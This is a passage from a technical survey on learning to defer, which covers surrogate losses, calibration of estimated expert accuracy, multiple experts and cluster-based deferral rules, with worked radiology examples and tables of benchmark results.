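This is a weighted sum of negative logarithms, with weights $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and a. The outputs q must add up to 1. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and setting the derivative for each output to zero gives $q_i = w_i / \lambda$, where $w_i$ is the weight on that output. The class probabilities add up to 1, so the weights add up to 1 + a(x), which must equal λ. Hence

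$$q_y = \frac{p_y(x)}{1 + a(x)}, \qquad q_\perp = \frac{a(x)}{1 + a(x)}.$$

Every output has the same denominator, so $q_\perp$ is the largest output exactly when a(x) exceeds the top class probability, which is when the optimal rule with γ = 0 defers.

If a scan has a 0.7 probability of tumour and the radiologist is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.39 for "tumour", 0.17 for "no tumour" and 0.44 for "defer", so the system defers. If the radiologist is right only 60% of the time, the outputs are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the system answers "tumour". Solving the second equation for a(x) gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy, although with a trained network this estimate can exceed 1.

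Consistency describes what happens at the minimum of the surrogate loss, which real training only approaches. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) shows that the excess error rate is at most √(16K × gap), where K is the number of classes and the gap is how far the surrogate loss remains above its minimum. With ten classes and a gap of 0.001, this only guarantees an error rate within 0.4 of the optimum, so experiments are needed to show whether the loss works at realistic sizes.

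### Tests on pictures, X-rays and tweets

For CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag simulated experts who always recognise the first k classes and guess at random on the rest. The classifier alone was right on 90.47% of test pictures. They compared their loss with the mixture loss and with a method that trains one network to classify and another to predict whether the expert is right, then defers to whichever is more confident. System accuracies in per cent were:

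| Classes the expert knows | Expert alone (expected) | Extra output, α = 1 | Extra output, α = 0.5 | Comparing confidences | Mixture loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 91.47 | 91.94 | 90.71 | 90.40 |
| 5 | 55 | 93.40 | 93.66 | 92.52 | 90.40 |
| 7 | 73 | 96.49 | 97.11 | 95.50 | 90.40 |
| 9 | 91 | 97.70 | 99.00 | 98.05 | 95.09 |

The number α multiplies the first term of the loss on cases the expert got right. Setting it below 1 makes the classifier concentrate on the other cases but makes the loss inconsistent. Averaged over all ten values of k, the consistent version (α = 1) beat comparing confidences by 0.45 percentage points. Setting α to 0.5 raised that gain to 0.99 points, so specialisation added at least as much as consistency did.

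The advantage was much larger with little data. With 2,000 training pictures and an expert who knew five classes, the extra-output loss reached 70.12%, compared with 62.33% for comparing confidences. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this partly to training one network instead of two.

They also simulated an expert with side information on CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 chest X-rays. In one setting the expert was always right when the X-ray showed a support device, such as a pacemaker, and right 70% of the time otherwise. They reasoned that an expert may know the medical history of patients with devices. They compared methods by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a negative one. At each method's best deferral rate, the new loss beat comparing confidences by 0.016 to 0.043 on the five conditions tested. The methods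 were closer on 24,783 tweets sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither. With an expert who was weaker on African-American English, accuracy was 92.9% for the new loss and 92.4% for comparing confidences.

### Training the classifier first or both parts together

Comparing confidences is an example of staged training, in which the designer first trains the classifier to make as few errors as possible on all cases, then fits the rejector. Joint training fits both at once. The two methods can give different results when the classifier is too simple to get every case right, because joint training can concentrate the classifier's errors on cases that the rejector defers to the expert.

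Suppose a classifier sees only the width of a shadow on a scan and can use only one cut-off, calling everything on one side of it a tumour. In this invented example, medium shadows are tumours and the others are harmless, so every cut-off gets at least one group wrong:

| Shadow | Scans | Radiologist's errors | Errors of classifier trained alone | Errors of classifier trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
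| Narrow | 350 | 10 | 0 | 350 |
| Medium | 350 | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide | 300 | 150 | 300 | 0 |

A classifier trained alone misclassifies the wide shadows, because they are the smallest group. The rejector then sends those 300 scans to the radiologist, who misreads half of them, so the system makes 150 errors. Joint training produces a classifier that misclassifies the narrow shadows instead. This classifier is worse on its own, with 350 errors, but the radiologist reads narrow shadows well, so the system makes only 10 errors.

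The example adapts a construction that Charusaie and colleagues used to prove how large the gap can be. They measure the complexity of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points to which the class can assign every combination of two labels. A single cut-off that can point either way has VC dimension 2. If the classifiers have dimension $d_H$, then for some dataset and expert, staged training has an error rate at least $1/(d_H + 1)$ higher than joint training. If the rejectors have dimension $d_R$, the worst-case gap for the best choice of model classes is at most $d_R / d_H$. With $d_R = 10$ and $d_H = 1{,}000$, that worst-case gap is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

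Joint training therefore matters most for small models. On CIFAR-10, Charusaie and colleagues found that its advantage over staged training shrank as they enlarged the classifier. Staged training has the advantage that its first stage can use cases with no recorded expert answer.

### Guarantees for limited models

Joint training with a consistent loss does not necessarily make a limited classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag tested their loss with linear models on 200 artificial datasets. With α = 0, which leaves the classifier to learn only the cases the expert got wrong, the loss beat comparing confidences by 6.4 percentage points on average. With α = 1, the consistent version, it only matched that method. Consistency assumes a model flexible enough to represent any rule, which a linear model cannot do.

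Realizable consistency is a different guarantee, which covers limited models. A loss is realizable-consistent for a class of models if, whenever some classifier and rejector in the class make no errors together, minimising the loss finds such a pair. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Who Should Predict?* that the extra-output loss lacks this property. Suppose the expert is right on a case and the network puts 0.9 on "defer" and 0.05 on the true class. The decision to defer is correct, but the loss is 3.10. Putting 0.5 on each would lower the loss to 1.39, so training uses the classifier's limited capacity on cases the expert will handle anyway.

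Their replacement adds the two outputs before taking the logarithm:

$$L_{RS} = -2 \ln \big( q_Y + \mathbf{1}[M = Y]\, q_\perp \big).$$

In the same example the loss is only 0.10. When the expert is right, the network can either defer or give the correct class, and the loss is the same either way. Mozannar and colleagues proved that this loss is realizable-consistent for linear models and many neural networks.

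They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a linear classifier and a linear rejector that together beat guessing by a fixed margin, even when a pair with no errors exists. The result holds unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses an expert who always answers 0. The system then answers 1 only where the rejector does not defer and the classifier outputs 1, which is the overlap of two half-spaces. Computer scientists already knew that learning such an overlap is hard. By contrast, linear programming quickly finds a single linear classifier without errors if one exists. The theorem also applies to the new loss. This loss is not convex, so gradient descent could get stuck, although it reached zero training error in the linear experiments.

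For moderate amounts of data, Mozannar and colleagues offer an exact method. For each training case i, let $r_i = 1$ if the system defers, $t_i = 1$ if the classifier is wrong and $e_i = 1$ if the expert is wrong. The number of system errors is the sum of $(1 - r_i) t_i + r_i e_i$. The product of two unknowns makes this hard to optimise, so they replace it with a new variable:

$$\min \sum_i \big( \phi_i + r_i e_i \big) \quad \text{with} \quad \phi_i \ge t_i - r_i, \quad \phi_i \ge 0.$$

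At the minimum, $\phi_i$ is 1 only if the classifier is wrong and the system keeps the case. Other linear constraints tie $t_i$ and $r_i$ to the linear classifier and rejector. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial software can solve exactly. An additional constraint can cap the deferral rate. In a test with 1,000 noisy artificial cases, the lowest possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact method had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new loss and 21.4% for the best older method.

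On real data the differences were much smaller. These are some of the accuracies that Mozannar and colleagues report, in per cent:

| Data | New loss | Extra output | Comparing confidences | Classifier's confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, no-error pair exists | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10H pictures | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| Hate speech | 92.4 | 91.3 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
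| COMPAS | 67.0 | 66.8 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| ImageNet-16H, most noise | 75.5 | 70.7 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 89.9 |

All but the first row use answers from real people. For these experiments, the new loss included an extra term, with a tuned weight, that trains the classifier on every case. The new loss had the highest accuracy on three of the nine tasks with human answers, and thresholding the classifier's confidence, which ignores where the expert is strong, had the highest on four. Three of those four used ImageNet-16H, which has only 1,200 pictures, so a difference of one percentage point is two or three test pictures. The results still suggest that the people in these datasets had few weak spots that a rejector could learn to exploit. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the comparison of confidences first.

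Earlier work left open whether a single loss could be both consistent and realizable-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report that Mao and coauthors settled the question in 2024 with a family of losses that have both properties.

### Charging for the expert's time

The extra-output loss needs a change when asking the expert has a cost. In its general form, the weight on each output is the largest cost of any option on that case minus the output's own cost. With a cost γ between 0 and 1, the average weights work out as

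$$w_y = p_y(x) + \gamma\,\big(1 - a(x)\big), \qquad w_\perp = (1 - \gamma)\, a(x).$$

Deferral has the largest weight exactly when a(x) − γ exceeds the top class probability, so the rule is still correct. However, the cost adds the same amount, γ(1 − a), to the weight of every class. Suppose there are 100 classes, γ is 0.1 and the expert is right half the time. Each class gains 0.05, for a total of 5, while the true class probabilities add up to 1. Two classes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 would have outputs 0.20 apart without the cost and 0.05 apart with it. A network trained on limited data can easily confuse two classes that close.

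Narasimhan and colleagues identified this problem in 2022, according to *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The extra amount acts as label smoothing, a technique that spreads some probability over the wrong classes, and here it makes the classifier underfit. Narasimhan and colleagues proposed a post-hoc estimator instead. The designer trains an ordinary classifier without reference to the expert or γ, freezes it, and then trains a separate function to defer when the classifier's chance of error exceeds the expected cost of asking the expert.

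The post-hoc method is a form of staged training and shares its weakness. On the shadows in the earlier example, it would make at least 150 errors. For a large network with a simple rejector, the bounds from Charusaie and colleagues suggest that staging can add only a little error, and the benefit of protecting the classifier from underfitting may well be greater.

### Several experts

A hospital with several radiologists also has to choose which one to ask. If deferring carries no penalty, the optimal rule is to defer to the radiologist most likely to be right on the scan, provided that radiologist's chance of being right exceeds the highest class probability. The extra-output loss extends to this setting with one defer output for each expert.

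Mao and colleagues designed losses for several experts that are both consistent and realizable-consistent. These losses cover joint training and, under some conditions on the experts' costs, a two-stage version in which the classifier is already fixed. The researchers also proved bounds that account for the chosen class of models and hold before training reaches the minimum. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes this work as the most general consistency analysis of learning to defer so far.

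Mao and colleagues' joint loss improved accuracy only slightly. They tested it with two simulated experts, each reliable on a different 30% of the classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of pictures, the system trained with it reached 65.4% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for the better of two earlier losses. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it reached 96.1% against 95.9%, but it deferred far more often. It classified only 27% of the SVHN cases itself, while the earlier systems classified 65% and 79%. A hospital with similar results would have to pay for much more of its radiologists' time to gain 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

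Adding experts can reduce accuracy. In principle it never should, because the optimal rule can ignore any expert who doesn't help. Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large image dataset, with simulated experts on dogs. Each expert was right on 85% of pictures of five particular breeds and 75% of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. As they added experts with different breeds, the accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system fell, although there was no penalty for asking an expert.

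The cause is visible in the minimiser. With J experts, the shared denominator grows from 1 + a(x) to

$$1 + a_1(x) + \dots + a_J(x).$$

Suppose the two most likely classes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, and every expert is right 80% of the time. The outputs for these two classes are 0.28 apart with one expert but only 0.06 apart with ten, which makes it harder for the classifier to learn which class is right.

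Liu and colleagues' remedy is to count at most one expert per training case. They apply the defer term only to the highest-scoring expert among those who answered correctly, so the total weight never exceeds 2, however many experts there are. Restricting the choice to correct experts also keeps the loss continuous. If the loss used the highest-scoring expert overall, it would jump whenever the top score passed from a correct expert to an incorrect one. They prove that their version is consistent and that it recovers both the class probabilities and the experts' accuracies.

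*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) removes the competition between outputs. One part of the loss trains the class probabilities, and a separate yes-or-no part for each expert trains the estimate of that expert's accuracy. When the loss is at its minimum, the probabilities and accuracy estimates are exactly right. Otherwise, the excess error rate is at most √2 times the square root of the loss's distance from its minimum, regardless of the number of experts, provided each expert's part has a weight of at least 1. The design is close to the older comparison of confidences, but it has a single training objective and a proof.

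*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to choosing what extra information the expert receives. It shows that a natural loss for this problem can select the wrong expert, even with two experts and one source of advice. Suppose the first expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without the advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The system should ask the first expert and skip the advice. A loss that multiplies an exponential term for the expert by one for the advice gives the two experts scores of 0.60 and 0.40, where lower is better, and so selects the second. The first expert's score includes its high expected cost with the advice, even though the optimal system would not use that advice.

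## Estimating how likely the expert is to be right

The optimal rule defers when the expert's chance of being right, a(x), exceeds the top class probability. A system can make this comparison correctly even with a poor estimate of a(x). Suppose that on a certain kind of scan the classifier is right 80% of the time and the radiologist 85%, but the system estimates the radiologist's chance at 99%. The system correctly defers, but its estimate implies one error per hundred deferred scans when the actual rate is fifteen.

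That prediction matters to anyone who audits the system. If the radiologist misreads far more deferred scans than predicted, the hospital can't tell whether the radiologist has got worse or the estimate was wrong from the start. It also matters when deferral has a cost, because the rule subtracts that cost from a(x). An estimate that is 14 percentage points too high cancels a cost of 0.14, so the system defers as if there were no cost.

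If several experts all cost the same, the system only needs to rank them correctly by how likely each is to be right. If a senior radiologist costs 0.05 more than a junior one, the system has to know whether the senior one is two percentage points more likely to be right or ten. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes choosing experts without training a rejector. The model outputs a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. If the set has more than one class, the system picks an expert using records of which classes each expert tends to confuse. These records pair answers with true labels but leave out the inputs, so they describe an expert's overall pattern of errors rather than the chance that the expert is right on a particular scan.

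### Estimates above 100%

In Mozannar and Sontag's extra-output loss, the defer output s is a/(1 + a) at the minimum, so the implied chance that the expert is right is

$$a = \frac{s}{1 - s}.$$

If s is 0.6, the estimate is 1.5, or a 150% chance. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) pointed out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that the estimate is above 1, which is impossible for a probability, whenever s exceeds 0.5. They found that this happens often in practice.

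Even for an expert who is never wrong, s should be only 0.5. If two classes are equally likely, for example, the ideal outputs are 0.25 for each class and 0.5 for s. No possible expert corresponds to a value of s above 0.5, but softmax lets the network produce one.

The loss on a single training case is lowest with s at 0.5 if the expert is right and at zero if not, so no single case pushes s past 0.5. But a network that fits its training cases closely will put s near 0.5 wherever the expert happened to be right, and a small overshoot on a new case then gives an estimate above 1. The formula also magnifies errors in s. For an expert who is right 80% of the time, s should be 0.444, but an s of 0.494 gives an estimate of 98%.

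Verma and Nalisnick tested the loss on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right on 75% of the pictures from five classes and guessed on the rest. The estimated probability that the expert was right exceeded 1 on 3,940 of the 10,000 test pictures. After these estimates were rounded down to 1, they still implied that the expert was certain to be right on those pictures, although this expert was never right more than 75% of the time. The expected calibration error was 7.58%.

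Using s itself as the estimate worked much worse. With an expert who always recognised seven of the ten classes, it gave a calibration error of 37.15%. Most of that error comes from the formula, since s should be about 0.5 on those seven classes, where the expert's true accuracy is 100%.

The fault doesn't always change who decides. If s is 0.6 and the class outputs are 0.3 and 0.1, dividing all three by 1 − s gives 1.5, 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps their order. But the fault can change the decision if the hospital subtracts a deferral cost of, say, 0.2. The system then compares 1.3 with 0.75 and defers. If the radiologist's real accuracy is 85%, it should compare 0.65 with 0.75 and leave the scan with the classifier.

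### A separate yes-or-no question for each output

Verma and Nalisnick replaced the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions. There is one for each class (is this the true class?) and one for the expert (is the expert right?). The network gives a score g for each question, and the logistic function σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) turns each score into a probability without reference to the others. With φ(g) = ln(1 + e^(−g)), which is the same as −ln σ(g), their one-vs-all loss on one case is

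$$L = \phi(g_Y) + \sum_{y \ne Y} \phi(-g_y) + \mathbf{1}[M = Y]\, \phi(g_\perp) + \mathbf{1}[M \ne Y]\, \phi(-g_\perp).$$

Suppose a scan shows a tumour, and the scores are 1.2 for "tumour", −0.8 for "no tumour" and 1.5 for the expert, which give probabilities of 0.77, 0.31 and 0.82. The first term adds 0.26 because the true class has a probability below 1. The second adds 0.37 for the probability on the wrong class. If the radiologist read the scan correctly, the third term adds 0.20; if not, the fourth adds 1.70. The extra-output loss has no equivalent of this fourth term, so after an expert's mistake it lowers s only indirectly, by raising the output for the true class.

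The expert's output is a valid probability because the logistic function always lies between 0 and 1. It also has the right target. For a fixed x, write u for σ(g⊥). The last two terms average to

$$-a(x) \ln u - \big(1 - a(x)\big) \ln (1 - u),$$

which is lowest at u = a(x). The system still defers when the expert's score is the largest, and Verma and Nalisnick proved that the loss is consistent. Its drawback is that the class probabilities need not add up to 1. In the example they total 1.08.

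They compared the two losses on CIFAR-10 in four settings. The expert either always recognised seven classes and guessed on the others, or guessed on everything, and the training labels were either the true ones or random. The expected calibration errors, in per cent, were:

| Expert | Labels | Expert's chance, extra output | Expert's chance, one-vs-all | Classifier's chance, extra output | Classifier's chance, one-vs-all |
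|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows seven classes | True | 3.32 | 1.68 | 7.92 | 6.92 |
| Knows seven classes | Random | 2.07 | 2.05 | 2.36 | 1.94 |
| Guesses | True | 3.72 | 0.68 | 7.22 | 6.47 |
| Guesses | Random | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

In the earlier test, with the expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes, the one-vs-all loss cut the error in estimating how likely the expert was to be right from 7.58% to 3.01%. The table shows that it improved the classifier's own probabilities much less. With true labels, these were still off by about seven points, more than the estimate for the expert.

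Verma and Nalisnick tested both losses on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of seven types of skin lesion. The simulated expert was a network that also received details such as the patient's age and sex. It was right on 74% of the images, but it recognised 95% of ordinary moles and only 21% of melanomas. They compared the predicted and true distributions of the expert's error using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match the other. The distance was 26.72 for the extra-output loss and 8.02 for the one-vs-all loss.

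The better estimates did not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the one-vs-all system had a modest lead at every level of expert skill tested. In a comparison with the extra-output loss and three other methods, with the share of deferrals capped, it did best on hate speech and galaxy classification and was about level with the strongest methods on skin lesions. The paper plots these accuracies as curves and does not give a table.

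### The repaired softmax

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) showed in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that dropping the softmax was unnecessary, and traced the fault to symmetry. A symmetric loss treats all K + 1 outputs alike, but the class probabilities must add up to 1, while the expert's accuracy is a separate number that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They proved that any deferral loss built in Mozannar and Sontag's way from a symmetric consistent loss gives an unbounded estimate of that accuracy, or a patched version of one, such as an estimate capped at 1.

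Their asymmetric softmax leaves the defer score out of the class probabilities. For the expert, it leaves out the top class instead:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{g_y}}{\sum_k e^{g_k}}, \qquad u = \frac{e^{g_\perp}}{e^{g_\perp} + R}, \qquad R = \sum_k e^{g_k} - \max_k e^{g_k}.$$

The earlier outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 correspond to exponentials in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. The new formulas turn these into class probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and an expert accuracy of 6/(6 + 1) = 0.86 instead of 1.5. They never change the decision about whether to defer, because the top class probability and the expert accuracy are both an exponential divided by itself plus R, so the higher score always gives the higher probability.

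The loss is the usual cross-entropy for the classes plus a yes-or-no loss for the expert:

$$L = -\ln p_Y - \mathbf{1}[M = Y] \ln u - \mathbf{1}[M \ne Y] \ln (1 - u).$$

Cao and colleagues proved that this loss is consistent and that its minimum gives the true class probabilities and the true a(x). They also tested all three losses. The table shows accuracies and the calibration errors of the estimated chance that the expert is right, both in per cent. The CIFAR-100 expert is simulated and knows 60 of the 100 classes, with the accuracy shown. The other rows use experts based on records of human answers.

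| Data | Accuracy, extra output | Accuracy, one-vs-all | Accuracy, repaired softmax | Calibration error, extra output | Calibration error, one-vs-all | Calibration error, repaired softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 94% expert | 81.31 | 80.36 | 80.70 | 11.10 | 7.34 | 5.96 |
| CIFAR-100, 75% expert | 75.95 | 77.19 | 77.52 | 18.70 | 6.10 | 5.58 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.18 | 96.00 | 96.35 | 6.64 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
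| Hate speech | 91.35 | 90.36 | 91.94 | 3.95 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 80 | 89.37 | 89.64 | 92.06 | 18.31 | 8.69 | 7.39 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 95 | 84.92 | 85.83 | 87.41 | 22.92 | 11.57 | 8.13 |
| Chest X-rays | 89.67 | 89.90 | 89.94 | 6.69 | 3.98 | 3.87 |

The repaired softmax had the lowest calibration error in every row, though its lead over one-vs-all was sometimes negligible. Accuracy did not follow calibration closely. With the 94% expert, the original loss was the most accurate despite having nearly twice the calibration error of the repaired softmax. On hate speech, one-vs-all more than halved the original's calibration error but was a point less accurate. The systems differed more clearly in how often they deferred. On CIFAR-10H, the original loss deferred on 59% of the pictures and the repaired softmax on only 6%, though their accuracy was almost the same.

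Researchers writing in 2026 accept that both replacements improve the estimate. Nalisnick and colleagues say both improve calibration, but that the rejector is likely to keep some error that no training can remove when the expert relies on side information. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* identifies a flaw in each. One-vs-all treats the classes as unrelated during training, although they are mutually exclusive. The repaired softmax has the right targets, but R contains class scores, so an error in the estimate for an expert also disturbs the classifier during training, and each additional expert can add to the disturbance.

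The effect was large on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose skills overlapped. As the number of experts rose from 8 to 32, system accuracy fell from 86.0% to 78.3% with the repaired softmax and from 90.1% to 88.0% with one-vs-all. A classifier working alone reached about 91%. The paper's own loss, which keeps the class and expert outputs separate, stayed at about 92%. On CIFAR-10H, with 20 recorded human answers per picture, the gaps were much smaller. The new loss reached 96.2%, one-vs-all 96.0% and the repaired softmax 95.3%. All these tests had at least five experts, so they are weak evidence against using the repaired softmax with a single expert.

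### Errors about the model and errors about the expert

A better estimate of the expert's accuracy cannot fix a wrong estimate of the model's. For example, a classifier might have 90% confidence on each of 100 similar scans but get only 80 right, when a radiologist would get 85 right. If the radiologist's time is free, the system should defer all 100 scans. But even with an exact estimate of the radiologist's accuracy, the system compares 0.90 with 0.85 and keeps the scans, making five more errors than the radiologist would.

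The next table gives the decision for several pairs of estimates, with the total loss for the 100 scans in brackets. With a deferral cost of 0.1 per scan, keeping the scans becomes the better choice, because the loss from deferring them is 15 for errors plus 10 for the radiologist's time.

| What is wrong | Estimate for model | Estimate for radiologist | Deferral free | Deferral costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
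| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.85 | Defer (15) | Keep (20) |
| Model overstated | 0.90 | 0.85 | Keep (20) | Keep (20) |
| Radiologist understated | 0.80 | 0.75 | Keep (20) | Keep (20) |
| Model understated | 0.70 | 0.85 | Defer (15) | Defer (25) |
| Radiologist overstated | 0.80 | 0.95 | Defer (15) | Defer (25) |
| Both overstated | 0.90 | 0.95 | Defer (15) | Keep (20) |

The system defers too rarely if it overestimates the model's accuracy or underestimates the radiologist's, and too often if it makes the opposite errors. If both estimates are ten percentage points too high, the errors cancel and every deferral decision is correct. An audit would still find that the radiologist makes 15 errors per 100 deferred scans, when the system predicted 5.

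The decisions alone don't show which estimate is wrong. The hospital can correct the model's estimate using only scans with known diagnoses. With two classes, for example, dividing the model's scores by a temperature of about 1.6 lowers an estimate of 0.90 to 0.80. To correct the estimate for the radiologist, the hospital also needs the radiologist's answers on those scans. One-vs-all allows a separate temperature for the expert's score, and when Verma and Nalisnick fitted one, system accuracy rose slightly. They knew of no general way to do this for the original softmax, because its outputs depend on one another.

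Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, studied the model's side of the comparison by estimating a classifier's expected loss on each input. They either trained a network to predict the loss directly or calculated it from class probabilities. For a weak CIFAR-10 classifier with an average loss of 1.30, the best direct predictor had an error of 1.09. Calculating the loss from a stronger network's probabilities cut the error to 0.28. Temperature scaling those probabilities raised it to 1.71, so applying a single correction to all cases can make the estimates for individual cases worse. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) instead uses expert feedback, gathered while the system is in use, to learn how accurate a fixed language model is on different inputs.

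The expert's accuracy can also change after training. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If the accuracy of the radiologist in the example fell by as much, from 85% to about 74%, the classifier, at 80%, would be the better choice by late morning. An estimate that was perfectly calibrated over the whole day would not reflect this decline.

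Mou and colleagues keep Mozannar and Sontag's loss but let the defer output depend on whether the expert's recent answers were right. In tests on pictures, chest X-rays and hate speech, with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, the system was more accurate than one whose rejector did not account for time. The system receives the expert's results only on cases it defers, and it reuses the last result until the next deferral. If it stops deferring after a run of mistakes, it gets no new results to show whether the expert has recovered.

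## Deferring by clusters of similar cases

The expert's accuracy on a single input is hard to estimate because each record shows only whether the expert was right once. The expert's average accuracy over a group of inputs is easier to measure. In a simple form of partial deferral, a designer can therefore sort the inputs into clusters with similar features and decide once for each cluster whether the classifier or the expert should answer.

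### The cluster rule

Suppose each input belongs to exactly one of K clusters. Let $w_k$ be the share of cases in cluster k, $m_k$ the classifier's accuracy there and $e_k$ the expert's. If asking the expert costs γ, the system defers every case in the cluster when

$$e_k - m_k > \gamma.$$

This is the optimal deferral rule with cluster averages in place of the probabilities for a single case. Deferring cluster k changes the system's accuracy by $w_k (e_k - m_k)$, regardless of which other clusters are deferred. No other rule that treats all the cases in a cluster alike has a lower expected loss.

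Suppose the hospital sorts its scans into four clusters:

| Cluster | Share of scans | Classifier's accuracy | Radiologist's accuracy | Radiologist's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine screening | 40% | 97% | 93% | −4 |
| B: follow-up after treatment | 30% | 90% | 91% | +1 |
| C: patient has an implant | 20% | 75% | 90% | +15 |
| D: blurred image | 10% | 70% | 65% | −5 |

The classifier alone is right on 87.8% of all scans and the radiologist alone on 89.0%. If γ is 0.05, the system defers only cluster C, so the radiologist reads one scan in five. The system's accuracy rises to 90.8%.

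A system that deferred the least confident 20% of scans would do worse. If the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy in each cluster, the system would send the radiologist all of D and half of C, and accuracy would be 88.8%. Half of the radiologist's time would go to the blurred scans in D, which the classifier reads better than the radiologist does. Deferring the rest of C as well would raise accuracy only to 90.3%, with 30% of scans deferred.

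Sending people the cases a model is least confident about is nevertheless common. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling historical documents, describes this as the dominant way to divide annotation between people and language models. It also cites a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues in which the method cut costs by 50% to 96%. Like Chow's rule, the method works best where people are about equally reliable on every kind of item.

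### What the averages hide

A per-case rejector is usually a neural network that needs thousands of records. The rule for four clusters needs eight accuracy figures, one for the classifier and one for the radiologist on each cluster, and only the radiologist's four require the radiologist's answers. People can also inspect the rule. A doctor who reads "scans of patients with implants go to the radiologist" can ask for the evidence or object.

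The price is that the rule ignores differences within a cluster. Suppose cluster B consists of two equal halves:

| Half of cluster B | Share of all scans | Classifier's accuracy | Radiologist's accuracy | Radiologist's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After drug treatment | 15% | 98% | 88% | −10 |
| After surgery | 15% | 82% | 94% | +12 |

The averages are still 90% and 91%, so the choice hardly seems to matter for cluster B. Deferring all of B along with C would raise accuracy from 90.8% to 91.1%. Deferring only the scans taken after surgery would raise it to 92.6% with half as much extra reading.

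The averages can also go out of date even if neither the classifier nor the radiologist changes. If the hospital starts to operate more often and surgical patients become 70% of cluster B, the classifier's accuracy in the cluster falls to 86.8% and the radiologist's rises to 92.2%. The radiologist's lead is then 5.4 points, enough to justify deferral at a cost of 0.05.

### How many labelled cases a cluster needs

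Suppose that in some cluster the classifier is right on 85% of scans and the radiologist on 90%. The hospital can measure this five-point lead on scans with known diagnoses that both have read. Score each scan +1 if only the radiologist was right, −1 if only the classifier was right, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is the lead L. If q is the share of scans on which exactly one of them was right, the variance of the score is

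$$v = q - L^2.$$

If their errors are unrelated, q is 0.90 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.22 and v is 0.2175. A reasonable standard is an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval for the lead will exclude zero. The number of scans this takes is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{L^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.2175}{0.0025} \approx 680.$$

If the classifier and the radiologist tend to fail on the same scans, the number needed is smaller, about 310 when q is 0.10.

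The number of scans needed rises steeply as the lead shrinks. About 100 scans would confirm the 15-point lead in cluster C, but the one-point lead in cluster B would take more than 13,000. A deferral cost increases the number needed, because the lead has to exceed the cost and not just zero. With γ at 0.03, confirming that a five-point lead justifies deferral takes about 4,300 scans.

Clusters therefore reduce the number of labels needed only when there are few clusters or the leads are large. A hospital that labelled scans at random would need to label about 6,800 to get 680 from cluster D, nearly as many as the 7,718 cases on which Madras and colleagues trained their COMPAS system. Choosing 680 scans from each of the four clusters would cut the total to about 2,700.

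A lower standard may be enough if the hospital only has to choose who reads the scans. If one reader is five percentage points more accurate than the other, it still has about a 14% chance of scoring lower on 100 labelled scans. Choosing the wrong reader adds five errors per 100 scans, so the expected loss is only 0.7 errors per 100 scans. With 30 labelled scans, the chance of choosing the wrong reader rises to about 28%.

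Searching through many clusters can also turn up large leads that are due to chance. Suppose the classifier and the radiologist are both right 85% of the time in each of 20 clusters, and the hospital labels 30 scans per cluster. The largest measured lead will still be about 17 points on average. The hospital can guard against this by choosing clusters on one set of scans and measuring their leads on another.

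Finding a useful way to split a cluster can take much less data than confirming a small average lead. If someone proposes in advance to split cluster B by treatment type, about 110 labelled scans from the cluster are enough to show that the radiologist's lead differs between the halves.

### Ways to form the clusters

The k-means algorithm needs no labels. It starts with K centres, assigns each input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its inputs, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The hospital could run it on every scan in its archive and save the labelled scans for measuring accuracy.

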